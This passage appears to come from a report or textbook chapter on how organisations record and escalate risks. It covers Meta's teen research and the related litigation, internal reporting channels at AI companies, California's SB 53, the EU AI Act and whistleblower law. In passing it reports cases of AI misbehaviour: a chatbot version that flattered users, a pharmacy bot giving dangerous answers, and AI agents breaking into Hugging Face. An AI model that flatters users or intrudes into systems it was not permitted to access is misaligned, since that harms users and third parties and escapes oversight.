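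Another way to keep a discussion out of court is to hold it with lawyers. *Attorney-client privilege* lets a client refuse to disclose confidential conversations held with a lawyer to get legal advice. Companies need this because managers who want to obey the law must be able to describe problems frankly to their lawyers. The privilege covers the conversation but not the underlying facts, so a company can't make a study secret just by emailing it to a lawyer. But lawyers can influence which studies employees carry out and how they describe the results.

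### What Meta's researchers found about teenagers

Meta's research on teenagers shows how internal records can be useful and why a company might regret having them. Instagram, which uses AI systems to choose what its users see, surveyed teenagers in 2019 about problems in their lives. Its researchers wrote on one slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The Wall Street Journal published the finding in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager.

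The company, then called Facebook, objected that the slide's headline left out an important condition. Its head of research explained in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021) that the figure covered only girls who had said they were struggling with body image. About a third of those girls said Instagram made them feel worse, 22% said it made them feel better and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who reported the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

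Facebook also released the slides with notes on their weaknesses. Fewer than 150 teenage girls in six countries had answered the questions about body image. They weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could easily have been anywhere from 25% to 40%. The survey also asked girls what they thought Instagram did to them, and their answers can't prove that it caused their problems.

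These objections are fair, but the company published them only after the leak. If the researchers had put the sample size and the missing condition on the original slide, executives and the public would have had a more accurate record. The survey was still a good reason to investigate further, even without proof of harm, because a third of girls with body image problems thought the product made those problems worse.

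In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta did try a method better suited to finding causes. It worked with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people gave up Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing Meta allege that it ended the research because of this result. A Meta spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025).

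A worrying result from a flawed study is normally a reason to run a better study. This one may well have been flawed, because people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better and say that they do.

### Did Meta restrict later research?

Two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had responded to Haugen's leak by controlling research more tightly. Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, alleged that lawyers had to approve sensitive research at every stage and that Meta had some evidence destroyed. He also alleged that outside contractors stored reports of harm so that Meta could claim not to know about them. In one of his studies, 44% of people using Meta's virtual reality headsets reported harm, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances, within three weeks. Meta then allegedly removed questions about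 psychological harm from the research because it didn't "want" the data.

Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, described leading research on children's safety in virtual reality but being unable to tell senators how many children were harmed there, because Meta had not allowed a study of the question. Senator Blackburn's office published a letter quoting guidance that barred researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image.

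The company in the invented example would do the same if it decided not to look. But the witnesses saw only parts of Meta, and Sattizahn's 44% figure shows that the company still allowed some research into harm. A company can also have good reasons to limit what researchers ask children about dieting, such as the risk of upsetting them.

In four internal documents from 2022 and 2023, Meta researchers described advice from the company's lawyers about research on teenagers. The documents provide evidence that doesn't depend on the witnesses' memories. Meta said they were privileged. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams noted that, while Meta was facing lawsuits, its lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work.

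Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the *crime-fraud exception*, which ends the privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe Meta had done this, but stressed that she wasn't deciding whether it had. Meta said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

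Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. The federal court found that versions of the research from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed, according to a brief supporting Meta from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). In June, a federal magistrate judge rejected the exception again but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

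The DC Court of Appeals let Williams's order stand in July. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have intervened only if the evidence "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion. Its decision is therefore not a finding that Meta committed fraud.

The business groups supporting Meta argue that lawyers routinely warn employees not to present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion. Such advice can be useful. A careful lawyer might have asked the researchers to add the missing condition to the "one in three" slide, which would have made the record more accurate. But blocking a study prevents any record from being made. A company could let lawyers comment on the wording of research while someone who isn't responsible for defending lawsuits decides whether the research goes ahead.

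### What the $17 billion settlement establishes

The 2021 newspaper reports led several states to investigate Meta, and 29 states sued the company in federal court in 2023. They alleged that it had designed features that made children use its apps compulsively, and that it had misled the public about the risks. According to the privacy group EPIC, the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages.

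The trial began in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, Meta and the states announced a proposed settlement, which also covered states that were not part of the trial. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion only if other large social media companies adopted similar protections, so the widely reported $17 billion is the maximum.

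Meta also agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. by default, and only a parent can lift either restriction. The California Attorney General's office announced these terms in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), when the deal still needed a court's approval.

Because the case settled, the jury never decided whether Instagram had harmed teenagers' mental health or whether Meta's executives had lied about it. Before the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled only that the evidence on these questions was strong enough for a jury to consider.

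The size of the payment doesn't prove guilt either. If Meta thought losing would cost $100 billion, paying $12.1 billion would make sense even if it believed it had an 87% chance of winning. Meta had told the court that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought this unlikely or impossible, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

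In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had hidden its knowledge of the sexual exploitation of children on its apps, and that this was a wilful breach of the state's consumer protection law. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict doesn't settle the other states' claims about mental health.

An executive at another company could draw the wrong lesson from this and conclude that Meta would have been safer if it had never surveyed teenagers. To prevent that, regulators have to make it risky for companies not to know too, for example by requiring them to do the research.

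### Compliance theatre

If regulators require records, companies may produce paperwork that makes them look careful but changes nothing, which critics call *compliance theatre*. Engineers in the Manchester study complained of tick-box compliance, and a risk acceptance record can easily become another form that people sign without reading.

Safety features can also be just for show. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that Meta's documents supported the states' theory that its tools for limiting time on the apps were a "public relations stunt". In one document, an employee suggested that the tools served as "proof points" but didn't reduce use. That candid document helped the states challenge Meta's public claims, so the risk that some safety work is just for show is not a good argument against keeping records in general.

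An auditor can check whether records affect decisions by counting refusals. If one in 20 proposed launches is dangerous enough to refuse, a committee that always recognises such launches has only about a 5% chance of approving 60 proposals in a row. An unbroken run of 60 approvals would therefore be suspicious, unless staff had withdrawn the worst proposals before the committee saw them. The auditor can also compare the harm predicted in each record with what happened. If the harm is usually several times higher than predicted, the people filling in the forms are either guessing or trying to please someone.

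This works only if the auditor can see the records and isn't afraid of the company. Under the settlement, an independent auditor will have wide access to information at Meta and can take concerns directly to the states' attorneys general. Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that whistleblowers and others see the auditor's role as a key part of the deal, though nobody thinks it is perfect.

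### Keeping people candid

Records can also make employees less frank. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose that organisations record cases where their usual rules failed, so that AI systems can learn the exceptions. But they warn that permanent records of failure that name people could discourage the frankness that makes such records useful. They base this warning on earlier research on silence and psychological safety and don't test it themselves. The warning fits Edmondson's finding that hospital units with more recorded errors may simply have had nurses who were more willing to report them.

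One response is to protect people who report problems. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. They have less reason to fear telling NASA the truth because it doesn't punish pilots. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

Protection of this kind can also hide information from people who have been hurt. To limit this, American patient safety law leaves patients' original medical records available as evidence, even though it keeps many of the reports that hospitals write to learn from errors out of court. The pharmacy chain could similarly remove the agent's name from the incident report but keep the transcript, and keep Marsh's name on the decision. The agent needs protection because she has little power, but Marsh has the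 authority to halt the bot and should have to answer for how she uses it.

The medical adviser's dissent is harder to make anonymous, because everyone knows who the adviser is. Recording it still lets Marsh choose the narrow block without pretending that everyone agreed, and whoever reviews the decision on March 19 will know what else to test. But an adviser who fears blame could object to every decision, and people would soon stop reading the objections. The chain can discourage this by requiring anyone who dissents to name the option they prefer and the evidence that would change their mind, as the adviser did.

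### Duties to report serious incidents

Governments can also limit companies' choice about what to record. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also requires large developers to give employees an internal channel for raising concerns.

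According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law is meant to let companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. California still has to decide how to sort the incident reports it receives and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of harm but only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Their providers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident is a widespread violation of people's rights or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that hasn't finished investigating can meet the deadline with an incomplete report.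 It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation.

The EU had planned to apply these rules from August 2026, but in July it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A separate duty to report serious incidents has applied to providers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025.

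In both California and Europe, the time limit for reporting an incident starts only once the company knows about it, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report any. The AI Act partly deals with this by requiring providers to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale.

SB 53 wouldn't cover the pharmacy chatbot, because the chain didn't develop a powerful model, and Article 73 would cover it only if the bot counted as high-risk, for instance as a medical device. Slow harms are also hard to fit into rules about incidents. A teenager whose body image gets worse over two years of using Instagram has no single incident to report, and a company may learn about such harm only by doing the kind of research that Meta did in 2019.

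## Internal reporting channels and the evidence that they work

The customer-service agent at the pharmacy chain could report the chatbot's dangerous answer only to her team leader, who made it sound minor. An *internal reporting channel* is a formal way to raise concerns within an organisation but outside the normal line of management. With one, she could have sent the transcript itself to someone with no stake in the chatbot.

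Many employers must have an internal reporting channel. American law requires listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. The EU requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up internal channels, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre.

### From intake to closure

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) shows how an internal reporting channel at an AI company is supposed to work. Employees and contractors can report to a manager, the Compliance team or the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI (2026) says the line began in April 2024. The company says it can't see data that would identify an anonymous reporter, though Compliance can exchange messages with them.

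The next steps depend on whether the report is about misconduct or an AI safety concern. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including deliberate breaches of AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is about harm that OpenAI's technology could cause, for example because a model behaves dangerously or a launch process has gaps.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
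| What they examine | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are making the decision with enough information |
| Who else may see it | The appropriate manager and, in serious cases, the board's Audit Committee | Senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| What the reporter learns | An acknowledgement, normally within two working days, an update within 30 days and some account of the outcome | That the review has finished |

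OpenAI states that its review of a safety concern is "not considered a formal investigation". It has a reasonable argument for this, because researchers often disagree about a model in good faith and a compliance officer can't settle those disagreements by interviewing them. But this approach lets Compliance close a concern after finding that the right people made the decision, even if they decided badly. Such a review could still have helped with version HH of GPT-4o, because Compliance could have asked whether the people approving the launch had read the testers' Slack discussion about flattery.

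The policy doesn't let Compliance halt a product during a review, and it sets no deadline for the review. If the pharmacy chain took 30 days to review the agent's report and left the bot unchanged in the meantime, another 600 customers could get the dangerous answer. The expected harm from those answers outweighs the drawbacks of blocking questions about blood thinners, so it would make sense to let whoever receives the report impose that block at once and to require the chief operating officer's signature to lift it.

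*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that technical staff on an AI project run by the US government be able to trigger an emergency pause themselves, and that anonymous dissenters be able to have a surrogate represent them. Nobody has tested this design, and staff might call pauses too often. But the surrogate could attend meetings about the concern and correct any misunderstandings, which an anonymous reporter can't do without identifying herself.

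### Why the second route has to be independent

In the earlier example, a chain of five managers delivered a warning intact about 33% of the time. Suppose a separate channel delivers it 50% of the time. If the two routes fail independently, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (0.67 × 0.50) ≈ 0.66

Suppose a company's normal reporting line delivers a third of warnings and a separate internal channel delivers half. If the two routes fail independently, adding the channel doubles the chance that a warning arrives, from a third to two thirds. The gain is smaller if both routes fail for the same reason. Suppose 40% of warnings concern a favourite project of an executive whom both the managers and the compliance staff fear, and neither route ever delivers those warnings. To keep the same averages, the normal line must deliver 55% of the other warnings and the channel 83%. If the routes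 fail independently on those other warnings, at least one route delivers about 92% of them, or 55% of all warnings. The normal line then adds only five percentage points to what the channel achieves alone, and most of the undelivered warnings concern the executive's project.

A company could also do better than 66%, reaching up to 83% (33% + 50%) if the channel worked in exactly the cases where managers block a warning. No real channel will match that well, but a company can get closer by sending reports about a product to people whose pay and promotion don't depend on it.

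### Do companies with more reports get into less trouble?

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) is the largest study of internal channels. It covers nearly two million reports made at more than 1,000 listed American companies, obtained from a firm that runs reporting systems. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and paid less when they had them.

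*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the researchers' own summary of an earlier version of their study, compares over 900 companies by how actively they used their internal reporting channels. A difference of one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one more active than five-sixths of the others, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and 8.9% less paid in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

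Stubben and Welch suggest that nearly all companies have problems, and that the number of reports mostly reflects how many of those problems managers hear about. Suppose staff at one company report 60 of its 100 problems, while staff at another report eight of its 80. The first company gets more than seven times as many reports, but its managers are unaware of only 40 problems, compared with 72 at the second. Edmondson suggested something similar about the hospital units where nurses recorded more errors.

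The study doesn't prove that the channels prevented lawsuits. The more active companies were also more profitable, and in a subsample, companies with weaker corporate governance used their channels less. Good managers may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. But a company with worse problems should get both more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of the benefit of a channel. It's hard to know which effect is larger.

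Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that hears about a problem early might fix it, but might also settle quietly with the victims or prepare a better defence. The reports covered matters such as harassment, theft and workplace safety, so they are weak evidence of whether a compliance team can recognise a dangerous chatbot.

### Do company hotlines answer?

Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested the reporting channels of 250 companies, drawn at random from 685 large American ones (Soltes 2018, *The Difficulty of Being Good*). He checked their phone lines and websites, then sent in four questions over two months about possible bribery, manipulated accounts, harassment and discrimination. He worded the questions so they would appear to come from an employee seeking guidance, and gave each company two weeks to respond.

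One in five of the large companies Soltes sampled had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a broken link or an email address that bounced. One supposedly anonymous email hotline accepted messages only from company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered the phone told Soltes he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his supposedly anonymous report. An obstacle didn't always make reporting impossible, since a company with a dead phone line might have a working website. Smaller companies may well do worse, since they are less likely to have compliance departments.

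The published version of *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) reports that only about 10% of companies failed to respond to hotline inquiries in time. This is good evidence that companies do not routinely ignore their hotlines.

The quality of the replies is less reassuring. In the bribery question, a city councillor who might later vote on planning decisions affecting the company wanted to use its car park for his child's school. Most companies sensibly asked for more information, but 46 gave a definite answer straight away, and they split about evenly on whether it was acceptable. Whether a model flatters its users dangerously is a harder question, and the compliance staff who receive it will usually know less about AI than about bribery.

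Among replies to the question about manipulated accounts, 18% of those signed by a named person also treated the matter as serious, compared with 4% of the others. Signing may not have caused the difference, because companies that take reports seriously may also be the ones that let staff sign their replies. The finding is still consistent with the case for putting an executive's name on a risk acceptance record.

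Soltes didn't send further information when companies asked for it, so he couldn't see whether they would have investigated properly or fixed anything. A company can have a hotline that takes reports well and still fail to investigate them. He quotes a manager at the security company ADT, whose ethics hotline received more than 100 allegations of fraud a year, none of which were adequately investigated before 2014. More than seven calls over two years pointed to one scheme, which cost ADT over $100,000. The manager thought that investigating the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

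### What AI companies have published

OpenAI first published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a controversy over the non-disparagement agreements it had asked departing staff to sign. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy limited to suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders who want to raise concerns, credits Anthropic in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) with being the first to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. But California's SB 53, which requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, was due to take effect two weeks later.

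Internal reports at Anthropic go to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Reports about Kaplan go to the company's president. Kaplan has the technical knowledge and seniority to act on a warning, which a compliance officer may lack. But he also helps lead the work an employee might be complaining about, so the channel isn't fully independent. Anthropic also has an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting safety improvements, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*.

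| Company | Whistleblowing policy as of January 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published, covering misconduct and AI safety |
| Anthropic | Published only for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google DeepMind | Not published |
| Meta | Not published |
| xAI | Not published |

Outsiders can't check an unpublished whistleblowing policy, and job applicants can't read it before they join, though the policy may still be good. xAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a private policy, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

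In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive at any leading AI company. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five most important. OpenAI said it had started the revision before AIWI sent its recommendations. AIWI found no way to appeal an outcome, and couldn't tell how independent the Compliance team is from the company's lawyers and executives. OpenAI's lawyers have a duty to protect the company, which may conflict with what the person reporting a concern needs.

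In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The policies often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto on major steps such as pausing development. An employee at such a company could use the reporting channel correctly and still not know whether her report had reached anyone with the authority to halt the system.

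These reviews assess written policies, and a company with a good policy can still have staff who are afraid to speak up. OpenAI had the most complete published policy when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, they are likely to influence the researchers' former colleagues more than the 13-page policy does.

Figures on how staff use the channels would be more informative. AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. It says Anthropic has informally given the evaluator METR some information on the use of its channel. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, for the reason Stubben and Welch give. A company could also take the faults that auditors or customers discovered and count how many its staff had already reported.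 If auditors found 20 faults and staff had reported only four, the channel would be missing most problems even if it received hundreds of reports a year.

### What California requires

SB 53 applies its channel requirement to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), gives them three main duties:

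- Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents must be able to report anonymously.
- The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
- The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

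The monthly update addresses the belief that reporting is futile, because an employee who hears nothing for months will reasonably assume that nobody is acting. The quarterly briefing should make it harder for directors to claim that they never received a warning, a claim that has protected directors in Delaware lawsuits. But the briefing is too slow to stop a harmful update. A report filed the day after a briefing might not reach the board for three months, whereas OpenAI released and withdrew its HH update within a week.

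AIWI noted that OpenAI doesn't explicitly promise the monthly updates or the quarterly briefings in its policy. OpenAI may provide both anyway, but employees can't tell from the policy. The company appears to offer more than the law requires in one respect, by letting all staff use the anonymous line.

Apart from breaches of SB 53 itself, the law's reporting channel covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The Tumbler Ridge attack left eight victims dead and 27 people wounded, which is below the threshold. Mental health crises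 among ChatGPT users wouldn't count either, however many there were, because each is a separate incident.

The Institute also points out that the law requires a "reasonable" process without defining the term, so a company could apparently put its own lawyers in charge. The law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify who sent an anonymous report, which can be easy when few people know about a problem. For example, an anonymous report on OpenAI's discussion of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account could have come from only about twelve people.

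In January 2026, the Institute counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both size tests, though others may have met them since. From January 1, 2027, California's Attorney General must publish annual figures on the employee reports the office has reviewed, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Those figures won't show how many concerns companies received and resolved internally.

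### Do channels contain complaints?

Critics argue that companies set up channels mainly to protect themselves. Soltes quotes a lawyer who said that many employers create hotlines "merely to help insulate themselves from legal liability" and never follow up. American sentencing rules give companies a motive to do this, because an effective compliance programme, including a hotline, can help reduce a fine by as much as 95%. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, a laboratory study from 2023, points to the risk that a channel makes a company look compliant when misconduct is common.

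The 90% response rate that Soltes found suggests that few large companies ignore reports completely. But a company can respond to a concern, review it for months and change nothing. Meanwhile, the employee may feel obliged to wait, and the company learns what she knows and perhaps who she is.

Defenders of internal channels reply that most people try them first, so it matters whether they work. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which rewards people who report financial wrongdoing. In 75% of successful cases in 2021, the whistleblower had reported internally first. But so had the people involved in 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented.

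The two percentages come from different sets of cases. If they described the same group of people, those who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC (95/75 divided by 5/25 ≈ 6.3). The true ratio could be quite different, but it is plausible that people who report internally first face more retaliation, because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

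Neither percentage shows how often internal reporting succeeds. Employees whose companies fixed the problem had little reason to contact the SEC, so the figures leave out most of the successes. If 1,000 people report internally, 900 get a proper response and the other 100 go to the SEC, the SEC's records contain only the 100 failures. Those records would look the same if all 1,000 had been ignored and 900 had given up.

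When a company closes an employee's concern, the employee has to decide whether to accept the result. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it rested on good intentions, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. That is a fair test, and some employees who apply it will conclude that their managers were right. But an employee who learns only that the review has finished can't tell what the reasoning was or whether there was any debate.

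## Whistleblowing to regulators and the public

An employee who thinks her company dismissed her concern too easily can drop it, resign or take it outside. *Whistleblowing* means that an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and *outside whistleblowing* means going to a regulator, legislator, journalist or the public. An outsider doesn't depend on the managers who softened or rejected the warning. But the employee usually risks more by going outside, and the person she tells may know much less about the system than her managers do.

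### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied how insiders in other industries came to speak up, to help governments design a whistleblower office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the wrongdoing and what happened afterwards.

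Many results are ranges because the sources often left a question unanswered. The lower figure counts only confirmed cases, and the higher one adds every unclear case.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went outside the organisation | 50% |
| Last report went outside | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
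| Career benefited | 17–30% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |

Fifteen of the 30 people first reported the problem inside their organisation, and at least 25 made their last report outside it. At least ten therefore reported it internally before going outside. Their employers had already had a chance to deal with the problem, though an employer may still see outside disclosure as disloyal.

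Many of the whistleblowers had mixed motives. A company can use an employee's grudge to discredit her, but her evidence can still be accurate.

Beri and Baker warn that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, and that it favours famous cases. This could greatly exaggerate how common retaliation is. If 20% of all whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and retaliation made a case five times as likely to become famous, it would appear in 56% of famous cases (0.2 × 5 / (0.2 × 5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.56), almost the same as the lower figure in the study. The sample is also small, so even if its 30 cases were typical, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

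Other studies, which didn't choose whistleblowers for their fame, also found that whistleblowers move towards outside bodies over time and that moral motives matter. In one, people who had reported pharmaceutical companies named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, although they stood to receive a share of any money the government recovered.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied a larger sample in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), tracing how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds that someone other than the company's management exposed, employees revealed 17%, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

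Employees were an important source, but other people exposed about five in six of these frauds. Exposing problems at AI companies may depend more on insiders. An investor can sometimes spot false accounts by reading them closely, but nobody outside OpenAI could have read the Slack discussion about version HH of GPT-4o before the launch.

Dyck and colleagues also found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person lost their job, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed after speaking up.

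Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the American False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what it recovers. Such rewards are most relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere, though this could also be because health care fraud is easier for staff to see. Like the 30 case studies, the research covers only wrongdoing that came to light.

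### OpenAI's exit agreements

Another obstacle for insiders at AI companies has been the *non-disparagement agreement*, a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign one that lasted for life, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed to reveal that it existed, the news site Vox reported in May 2024.

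The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement with OpenAI, and he expected to lose the money. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down because of the media coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection.

In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Several signed anonymously. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and asked companies to do four things:

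- Stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
- Create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation.
- Support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- Not retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed.

The last request is modest, because it applies only once the internal routes have failed. But companies and employees will often disagree about whether those routes have failed. Under the policy described earlier, OpenAI can close a safety concern once it finds that the right people made the decision. The company might then consider the matter settled while the employee still thinks the decision was dangerous.

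### Dangers that break no law

The signatories also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them. In most American states, an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid. Most laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers cover reports of illegal conduct, often in a particular field such as finance. They may not protect an employee who reports that a chatbot flatters people who have delusions, because such flattery is legal.

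Sayidali and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. If an employee had foreseen the attack and told a government body that the model was dangerous, it's unclear whether the law would have protected her, because the company might not have broken any law yet.

Legislators have a reason to limit whistleblower protection to reports of illegal conduct. Courts can decide whether a company broke a rule, but they are poorly placed to decide which of two groups of researchers is right about a model. If any sincere concern earned protection, an employee facing dismissal for poor work could raise one to make herself harder to fire.

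For decades, some laws have protected whistleblowers who report serious dangers even if nobody has broken the law. The U.S. Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. The employee must be able to say what could happen and why it is serious, so a general fear of AI wouldn't qualify. British law has similarly protected workers since the late 1990s if they report what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety. This matters for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

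### Who has protection now

The main rules that could apply to an employee of an AI company in the United States or the EU differ a great deal. The last row of the table describes a proposal.

| Rule | Who it protects | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most powerful models | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The Attorney General, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate | A lawsuit for court orders and legal fees |
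| New York labour law | Current and former employees and individual contractors in any industry | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees in any industry | Breaches of law, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay and damages |
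| EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act | Anyone who learns of a breach through their work, including contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | Varies by country |
| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former AI employees | Breaches of law, or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | The employer and the federal government, including Congress | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

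SB 53 sets the same high threshold for catastrophic risk in external reports as in internal ones, and it protects only some employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law may therefore not cover an engineer who designs ChatGPT's personality, or the concern she wants to report. She would still have California's general protection for employees who report illegal conduct.

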